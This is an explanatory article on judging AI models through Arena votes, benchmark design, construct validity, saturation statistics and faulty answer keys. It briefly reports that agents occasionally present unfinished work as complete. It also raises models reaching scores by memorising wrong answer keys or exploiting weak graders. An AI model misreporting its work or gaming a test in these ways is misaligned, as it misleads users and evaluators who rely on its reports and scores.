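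One likely reason is that when prompts are easy, voters, like individual users, choose based on tone and presentation. Accuracy may also be a factor. When Arena gave more weight to factuality in July, OpenAI's models mostly rose, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level.

Arena's web development board separates the leading models more clearly than its text board does. Fable 5.2 led the web development board with 1824 points and the tenth model had 1743, which means Fable 5.2 would win about 61% of comparisons between the two. On the text board, the first-place model would beat the tenth only about 54% of the time. Voters can open a web page and click its buttons, so they probably notice failures there that they would miss in a written answer.

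For agents, which can work for many steps and produce dozens of files, Arena doesn't use paired votes. On the board it launched in June 2026, Arena assigns each session a model at random and records what happens. The original version combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
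- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

For each signal, the board estimates how much better results are with a given model than with a randomly chosen one, then averages these differences into a "net improvement". Random assignment matters because the best models might otherwise get the hardest jobs. In the November ranking, Fable 5.2 led with 27.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 had 19.1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh with 13.9%.

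The last two signals don't depend on the user's opinion, so a model's charm affects this board less than the text board. The other signals do depend on it, and Arena found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which a trusting user may well approve. Arena revised the signal for corrections in September, because the old version gave no credit to a model that needed no correction, and the signal for failed commands in October. Scores from before and after these changes aren't comparable.

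### Which questions a vote can answer

Votes are the right evidence of what people like. A company choosing a model to chat with the public or draft web pages needs to know this, and an answer key can't measure it. The company should use the leaderboard closest to its own work, check whether the score is preliminary, and convert the score gap between models into a win rate before paying more for a higher-ranked one. If the model in first place wins only 53% of comparisons, price or speed may matter more. The company's customers may also have different tastes from Arena's visitors.

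Because the ratings are only relative, votes can't show whether either answer was good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' expectations have risen, so people may judge the same model more harshly than they did a year earlier.

Votes also can't settle a question that most voters are unable to check. When Arena compared fields of work, models' claims were least accurate on legal and government tasks. A lawyer choosing between two models for research needs to know which one gets the law right, and votes for the clearer explanation don't measure that.

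## Stating the capability to be tested

An evaluator has to state what a model is supposed to be better at, because otherwise no result can count against it. Voters on Arena don't have to explain this when they pick the better answer. A typical launch-week claim, such as "GPT-6 Astra is much more powerful than GPT-5.6 Sol", doesn't specify the work, the margin or the conditions, so if Astra loses on one test, its supporters can always point to another.

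### Splitting the sentence

The sentence contains at least five claims, about domain, difficulty, length of task, reliability and cost. Some of them could be true of Astra and others false.

OpenAI's launch page calls Astra state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. An evaluator still has to pick one of these domains, choose the tasks and put a number on "much". The claim might then be that Astra solves at least 10 percentage points more of a given set of software tasks than Sol. If the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely below 10 points, the result counts against the claim, even if Astra is ahead. If the interval includes 10, the test is inconclusive and needs more items. A domain may also need to be split further, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's analysis on long office assignments was better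 than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

A higher average can also come entirely from easy tasks. In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the agent that did best scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but under 50% on even the easiest tier of the paper's own benchmark. A claim about difficulty might be that Astra solves a fifth of the tasks Sol fails. To test it, the evaluator also has to rerun Sol on those tasks. If Sol solves each of 40 tasks half the time, one run leaves about 20 failures, and a second run would solve about 10 of them. If Sol solves as many of its failed tasks on the rerun as Astra does, the claim fails.

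Task length matters because an overall score can hide how a model performs on long tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, reports that its tasks take an expert 7 hours on average and sometimes several weeks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, but a few very long tasks can pull the average well above the typical length, so a good overall score may mostly reflect work of a few hours. To support a claim about day-long work, the evaluator must report results for day-long tasks separately, and the claim fails if Astra's lead disappears on those tasks.

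Ranking models by reliability instead of average success can reverse their order. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 40, while a second has a 70% chance on every task. The second has the higher average, 70% against 60%. But if each model attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 60 tasks and the second on about 17, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. Someone who claims that Astra is more dependable should say how many attempts in a row must succeed, and concede that the claim is wrong if Sol completes more tasks by that standard.

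Cost is the easiest of the five to check. In one comparison by Artificial Analysis, Astra at maximum effort cost $7.09 per task, about 15% more than Sol, and scored 7 points higher. It also matched Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, at about 40% lower cost. Running time matters too. OpenAI reported that on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for Sol. A rerun in which Sol matched Astra's score in the same time would count against that claim.

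### Construct validity

Even a precise claim is no use if the test measures something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability being tested. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers had to judge tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Benchmarks for "reasoning" in a language model pose the same problem, because reasoning can't be observed directly either.

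Many tests are less valid because they require skills other than the one they are named for. For example, Yi-34B-Chat scored below chance on GPQA Diamond because it had trouble with the strict answer format. Evaluators can test formatting separately or allow retries.

Sometimes a benchmark score depends mostly on a skill other than the one being tested. BBQ, a test of social bias, has an item about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer John because it is biased, or only because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

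A test can also use items that don't represent the field. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score there wouldn't predict how well a model performs on problems with larger numbers.

Finally, people may claim more from the score than it supports. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of medical exams. A model that does well on them can answer exam questions, which is a small part of what doctors do. Similarly, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that Astra is the world's most intelligent model.

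A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the capability it tests. Desai and colleagues found that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks with the same label did, which would be unexpected if the labels described separate abilities. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

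These results may partly reflect the choice of models. The open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a far larger model tends to score higher on almost every test, so scores on any two capability tests correlate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability from the analysis. Differences between domains could still matter among frontier models, which are much closer in general ability.

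### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors made.

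Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and misses benchmarks that companies release outside these conferences, including some of the most widely quoted ones. Still, the figure for statistics is so low that better coding would hardly change the conclusion. Missing statistics are also the easiest gap for an outsider to fill, since anyone who knows the score and the number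 of items can work out a rough standard error, but a missing definition can't be calculated.

The review ends with eight recommendations for people building benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any component skills separately.
2. Measure only that ability, and check how much the answer format and other skills affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
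4. If the benchmark reuses older material, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items back.
6. Justify the number of items and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the models' errors to see whether they come from the ability in question.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure, including its limits.

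Evaluators can use the same list to inspect an existing benchmark. Bean and colleagues apply it to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider the benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics, though its creators did no error analysis and contamination has probably raised scores. They are more cautious about treating the results as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

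### Most capable at what?

Epoch AI's capability index put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering. Lee's full breakdown also covers mathematics and GPT-5.6 Sol, with each subject score based only on benchmarks in that subject:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
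| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

Astra's score of 170 was a record for mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, this means Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall score of 170 would be expected to. The scale rates models against one another, so the score doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute sense.

Both gaps between Astra and Fable are small. Epoch AI gave o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for Astra's and Fable's overall scores are about as wide, they overlap. The software scores are probably even less certain, because they are based on fewer benchmarks, as few as two for some models. Epoch AI also estimated that the best scores had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a 2-point lead would equal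 about seven weeks of progress.

Fable's lead in software is still more believable than three points alone would suggest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in most generations of Claude models, months before Astra came out.

"Software engineering" may be too broad a description of the capability to be tested. OpenAI called Astra state of the art in it, Epoch AI put Astra behind Fable, and Artificial Analysis found the two equal in the comparison that used Claude Code. These results come from different tasks and set-ups, so they don't contradict one another.

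### Which domains should count

People who want a general benchmark can't leave the choice of domain to each user, and they disagree about how to make it.

GDPval draws its tasks from occupations that make up a large part of the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector chose the occupations that earn the most in total and work mainly on computers. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year, and 1,320 tasks. Each occupation has about 30 tasks, so a plain average counts all occupations equally, regardless of how much they earn. The tasks come with full instructions and leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on proprietary software, so GDPval represents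 only part of what people in those occupations do.

Sun and colleagues expressly avoided ranking industries by economic size when they built *Agents' Last Exam*, although people sometimes group it with GDPval. They started from the US government's classification of occupations, grouped jobs that use software in similar ways and dropped sectors whose core work isn't digital. This gave them 55 subfields, and they found that 13 were missing from all 16 major earlier benchmarks they checked.

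Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject both approaches in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit most from the strongest models, so they consider it a mistake to spread a test across the economy. GDPx covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

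The best model scored only 12% on GDPx, and different models led in different domains. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall and in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. Astra led in AI research and materials science. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and had a narrow lead in software engineering. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law, so those tasks can't yet help anyone choose between models.

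Some of the differences come from safety classifiers, filters that stop a model from answering certain requests. Kan and colleagues say these filters lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and they also published a ranking without the three affected domains. The right ranking depends on the claim being made. A security team needs to know what the product on sale will do for it with the filters on, while someone studying what the underlying model can do needs a test without them.

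The argument for GDPx depends on a revenue forecast that may be wrong. Its creators were also pleased that the ranking matched their own impressions of the models, but impressions are weak support for a benchmark meant to improve on them. Their choice still makes sense for following the frontier, because a model may improve a lot at chip design without getting noticeably better at routine office work. GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* are better starting points for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect, because they were designed for breadth.

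A third option is to test the work people already give to AI. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) starts from records of AI use but warns that a task's presence in them doesn't show that a model can do it reliably. Tests chosen this way would also miss work that people don't yet trust AI to do.

GDPx is of little use to an insurer choosing a model, because a good average across 44 occupations may hide poor results in the few the insurer employs. The insurer could instead test whether, on 200 recent claims files that each took an adjuster two to four hours, the new model meets the company's standard at least 10 percentage points more often than the current one, at no higher cost per file.

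## Telling whether a benchmark still separates the leading models

If the insurer's current model already meets the company's standard on 186 of the 200 claims files, the new one can gain at most 7 percentage points, so it cannot show the claimed 10-point improvement, however good it is. Public benchmarks have the same problem. Before using one, an evaluator has to find out whether it still has discriminative power, meaning that it can show real differences between the models being compared.

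A benchmark can fail to separate models because they all score near its ceiling or its floor. The ceiling is the highest score a model can reach, often a little under 100% because some of the reference answers are wrong. The floor is the score of a model that can't do the task at all, which is zero on most benchmarks but about 25% when a model can guess among four options. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that chance could explain the differences between them. It has stagnated when the best models are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling.

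High scores alone don't show that a test is saturated. If two models score 96% and 92% on 2,000 items, the gap is more than five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. On 50 items the same gap is less than one standard error.

### Why items of middling difficulty are the most informative

Exam designers have long had this problem with students, and researchers now apply their solution, item response theory, to language models. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the usual version, in which each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. A common way to write the chance P that a model solves an item is

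P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The probability that a model solves an item follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability increases. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty solves it half the time. The item's discrimination determines how steeply the curve rises at that point.

A small increase in ability raises P by aP(1 − P) for each unit of ability, so the curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The answer is also partly random, with a variance of P(1 − P). Statisticians define an item's information about ability as the square of the slope divided by that variance:

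information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an item that a model solves half the time. It falls to 0.0475, about a fifth as much, for an item the model solves 95% of the time, and to about a twenty-fifth as much at 99%. One hundred items that the leading models solve 95% of the time therefore give as much information about their ability as 19 equally discriminating items that they solve half the time. Very hard items give just as little information, since P(1 − P) is the same for an item solved 5% of the time as for one solved 95%.

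If two models score 10 percentage points apart when they average 50%, the same difference in ability would put them only about 2 points apart when they average 95%. The standard error of each score on 100 items shrinks too, but only from 5 points to 2.2, so the difference is much harder to detect.

P here describes a single item, not the benchmark's average. Suppose the leading models all solve 420 of a benchmark's 500 items every time and never solve another 40. Only the remaining 40 can separate them, and every score must fall between 84% and 92%. Even a benchmark with an average of 50% could be useless for separating the models if they always solve half its items and never solve the other half. An evaluator who can get item-level results should count the items on which the leading models differ.

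The formula also assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every item. Real models have specialities, so *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* adds a term for how well each model suits each item.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 items that each combine several kinds of thinking, shows how to use the theory as a check. It fitted the item difficulties to the results of 47 model configurations. The strongest configuration had an ability of about 1.63, and many items had difficulties above that, so it would fail them more often than not. In May 2026 that left plenty of room for stronger models to score higher, though several have come out since. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives most weight to items whose difficulty is close to the frontier models' ability, and reduces that weight if developers may have trained on the item. This weighting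 is an assumption of its model, not a measured result, but it is sensible because a hard item stops being hard for a model that has memorised the answer.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to count the popular benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. They searched 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, usable leaderboards and, in most cases, appearances in at least five reports. They then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and the scores of its top five models.

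The study's saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and m is an effective number of items. The index is 1 if the models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of them very high. The headline that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is based on those 29.

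That headline depends heavily on m. The standard formula uses the number of items, n, but the study uses its square root. Suppose the top model scores 88% on a 500-item test and the fifth scores 81%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so

SE = √( (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 22.4 ) ≈ 0.108

R is then 0.07 / 0.108, or about 0.65, and the index is about 0.66, near the top of the moderate range. If the formula uses all 500 items instead, the standard error falls to 0.023, R rises to about 3.1, and the index is below 0.001. The 7-point gap is clearly real by ordinary statistics. Taking the square root of the number of items treats the benchmark as if it had only 22. With that few items, two models would have to differ by about 21 points to pass the usual 95% test.

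Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost automatically. Their worry is reasonable, but the square root is a compromise and doesn't estimate how uncertain the scores really are.

The study works through five real benchmarks and gives enough figures to recalculate the index with the full n. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, LiveBench is a regularly updated mix of tasks, LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions.

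| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.0001 |

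LiveCodeBench goes from high saturation to very low. The order of the five benchmarks is the same under both formulas, and the order of the whole sample changes little. In the study's sensitivity table, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five also changes the category of about half the benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues say that most of these moves are between neighbouring categories. Still, a larger m lowers the index unless the models tie, so using the full n could only reduce the count of 29.

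Using the full n doesn't give a trustworthy count either, because the index's categories don't suit it. MATH-500's top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That gap is 1.4 standard errors, well within chance, yet the benchmark's recalculated index is in the low range. Five equally accurate models with independent errors would typically have scores spread over about 1.6 of these standard errors, giving an index of about 0.07, which is also low. Ordinary standard errors also leave out differences in prompts and settings, which can be large when a leaderboard combines results from several sources.

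The index also doesn't distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones, so the 29 include both. The study's definition of saturation requires top scores near a benchmark's ceiling, but the calculation uses the best score so far as the ceiling, which means every benchmark meets the requirement. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its leading models scored only about 79%.

The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks separate the leaders better than others, but weak evidence for "nearly half". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) similarly takes the important result to be that top scores are bunched together, which makes small differences hard to interpret but doesn't make a benchmark invalid. The data are also ageing. The study's example entry for GPQA Diamond has Grok 4 first with 87.7%. The entry also lists 564 items, when the benchmark has 198.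 Correcting the count raises the index from about 0.80 to 0.88, which is still high.

### Which benchmarks last longer

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. The raw age trend was modest and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. Older benchmarks have had more time to influence how developers train their models, which would explain the pattern, but the study can't show that this is the cause.

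The result for size is partly built into the index, because the standard error shrinks as the number of items grows. With top scores of 88% and 81%, the index is 0.66 for 500 items but about 0.18 for 8,000. Larger tests do make it easier to tell models apart, so the advice to build them is sound, but it can be derived from the formula without a survey. Adding thousands of easy items would lower the standard error without adding much information.

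Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended tests were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Tests in several languages looked less saturated, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of a similar age.

The finding on private test sets has had more attention than it deserves. In their slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets among the myths about what prevents saturation and say they have "no protective effect". But the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to show whether private tests last longer. If private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 29 in 60, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four had saturated, so even that result would barely have counted as evidence of an advantage. The main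 purpose of private tests is to stop models from learning the answers, which is a different problem from saturation.

Stagnation needs a different response from saturation, because a stagnant test may start to separate models again. Akhtar and Reuel's slides give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a benchmark where a breakthrough in model design can end a plateau. But scores can also bunch together because the grading is noisy, some items are broken, or the task has no single right answer.

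In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the same index to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation. Majumdar argues that the prompt for a piece of writing leaves out information about the reader's taste that no model can recover, which limits how reliably any model can produce the expected output. That may be right, but a grader who can't tell good writing from very good writing would produce the same pattern. An evaluator can check for this by having the graders mark pairs of texts whose difference in quality is already clear. If the scores don't differ, waiting for a better model won't make the benchmark separate models.

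### How quickly tests fill up

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped build it, and the leading models at first solved under 2% of its problems. Reasoning models improved so quickly that Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Epoch AI had said on its site that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

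The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at launch. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, and that a second run also solved six, but not all the same ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed faulty problems, leaving 43, so scores from before and after that month aren't strictly comparable. On the revised set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

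The test had stopped separating the leading models slightly earlier. Astra set the record, but its lead over Fable 5 was only about three problems, or 1.4 standard errors, which was too small to show that Astra was better at this kind of mathematics.

The S-shaped curve helps explain why the useful period was so short. If ability had risen steadily over those 14 months and all the problems had been equally hard, the best score would have been between 20% and 80% for only about six months. Real problems vary in difficulty, which stretches this period, so the estimate is rough. But an evaluator who chooses a test because the best model scores 60% on it shouldn't expect to use it for years. An evaluator who wants to use the same test for two generations of models needs to start with one on which the current best model scores fairly low.

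Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes a verified score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. On that setup, the benchmark still separates the two leading models and leaves room for higher scores. On a second setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, ARC Prize measured between 96.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra at every level of reasoning effort, so the benchmark is saturated there. Whether a benchmark is saturated can therefore depend on the test conditions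 as well as the models.

### When every model scores near zero

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one can fail to separate the leading models if the new test is too hard. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025), published five days after Tier 4's release, reported 6.3% for the best model and 0% for most leading ones, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1. Those three models were all below the range the test could measure, so their identical scores don't mean they were equally good at mathematics.

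Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more recent case. The benchmark consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved as of August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Epoch AI also tested two older OpenAI models and two Claude models, including Fable 5.1, and none of them solved any.

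Any solution to such a problem is remarkable, but the scores are weak evidence of how the five models compare. If all five were equally able, the same model would still get both solutions about a fifth of the time. And a model that scores 0 out of 68 could have a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Repeated attempts help more. Across all of Epoch AI's runs, including some with larger budgets, Astra solved those two problems in all ten attempts, so its success on them wasn't luck. It also solved three others at least once. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run alone. Epoch AI didn't make these extra attempts with the other models.

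Low scores can also come from a requirement that has little to do with the ability being tested. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. If a benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a model could find a proof and still score zero because its budget ran out during the translation. Before concluding that a task is beyond every model, an evaluator should read some failed attempts and try a larger budget or partial credit. If all the scores stay near zero, easier items will separate the models better.

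### What a saturated test is still good for

Easy items don't help much in ranking strong models, but they are good for detecting faults. Suppose a hosting fault ruins 4% of a model's answers at random. On 500 items that the model normally solves 97% of the time, its expected score falls to about 93%, a drop of nearly three standard errors. On 500 items that it solves half the time, its expected score falls from 50% to 48%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Running a saturated benchmark regularly is an inexpensive way to check whether a product has broken, though it would still miss a fault as rare as the one that first affected Claude in August 2025.

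Single problems can also help separate models. Epoch AI points out that if a later model failed on an Erdős problem that an earlier model solved, this would suggest that the later model is weaker at mathematics. The evidence is much stronger if the earlier model solved the problem in six out of six attempts rather than one out of three.

Saturation also depends on which models are compared. A test on which every frontier model scores 97% may still separate small models that score between 40% and 70%, because its items are moderately hard for them. Someone choosing a small model to run on a laptop can therefore use it. Someone choosing among frontier models can use it to rule out a candidate that scores far below the rest before running longer tests.

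When scores are nearly equal, the evaluator can compare the resources the models used. On the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra's full run cost $17,332 at maximum effort and $23,457 with reasoning turned off, though the scores differed by only about 2 points. ARC Prize also counts the actions a player takes. At maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which a count of completed games wouldn't have shown.

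Even a correct answer may contain information that its score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy items can predict its ability on hard ones. The researchers selected items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, drawn from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They kept only the new models' correct answers to these items, with the full record of how each model had reached them. An AI judge compared the records in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into predictions for 16 models.

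The average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline assumes no progress, so it is easy to beat when models are improving. But three other methods, including one that relied on features such as answer length, didn't do significantly better than the baseline, so the judge was probably responding to more than style.

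The method isn't ready to replace harder tests. In science and mathematics it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, the kind of new model an evaluator most needs to measure correctly. The judge also needs the model's reasoning, which many commercial developers don't release in full. Without it, the error was three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

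## Checking the questions and the grading for errors

A model can also lose marks because of errors in the benchmark. The answer key may contain a mistake or accept only one of two reasonable readings of a question, or a code test may reject a program that works. Other errors give a model marks it hasn't earned, for example when a test barely checks the feature that the task describes.

### False ceilings and false rankings

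Suppose a benchmark's grader marks every correct answer wrong on a tenth of the items. A perfect model would then score 90%. A score of 94% should worry the evaluator, because a model can only reach it by matching some of the wrong answer keys, perhaps because it saw them in training, or by exploiting a weakness in the grader.

More generally, let f be the share of items that reject every correct answer and g the share that accept any answer at all. A model that solves a share p of the sound items can expect to score

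score = g + p(1 − f − g)

With f = 0.10 and g = 0.05, a model that solves 80% of the sound items scores 73%, and one that solves 70% scores 64.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, but their order stays the same because the faulty items affect both models in the same way.

Faulty items can change how models rank. Suppose ten of a test's 100 items have wrong answer keys. Model A solves 88 of the 90 sound items and matches none of the wrong keys, so it scores 88. Model B solves 84 of the sound items but has memorized six of the wrong keys, so it scores 90 and ranks first. The danger is greatest on a nearly saturated test, where strong models solve almost every sound item and the faulty ones account for most of the remaining differences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before researchers removed the invalid questions and second from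 the top afterwards, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025).

### The FrontierMath audit

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem when Epoch AI built the benchmark. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the error rate was estimated at 7% at the original release. By October 2025, the group knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

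These estimates were far too low. Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had reviewed the whole set. It released the corrected version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, for a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

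If each of these errors had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4. The true ceilings were probably somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes guess what an ambiguous problem means. Even so, the errors change how earlier results should be read. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than 120 runs of various models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. Many of those problems may instead have contained errors that would make the grader reject a correct answer.

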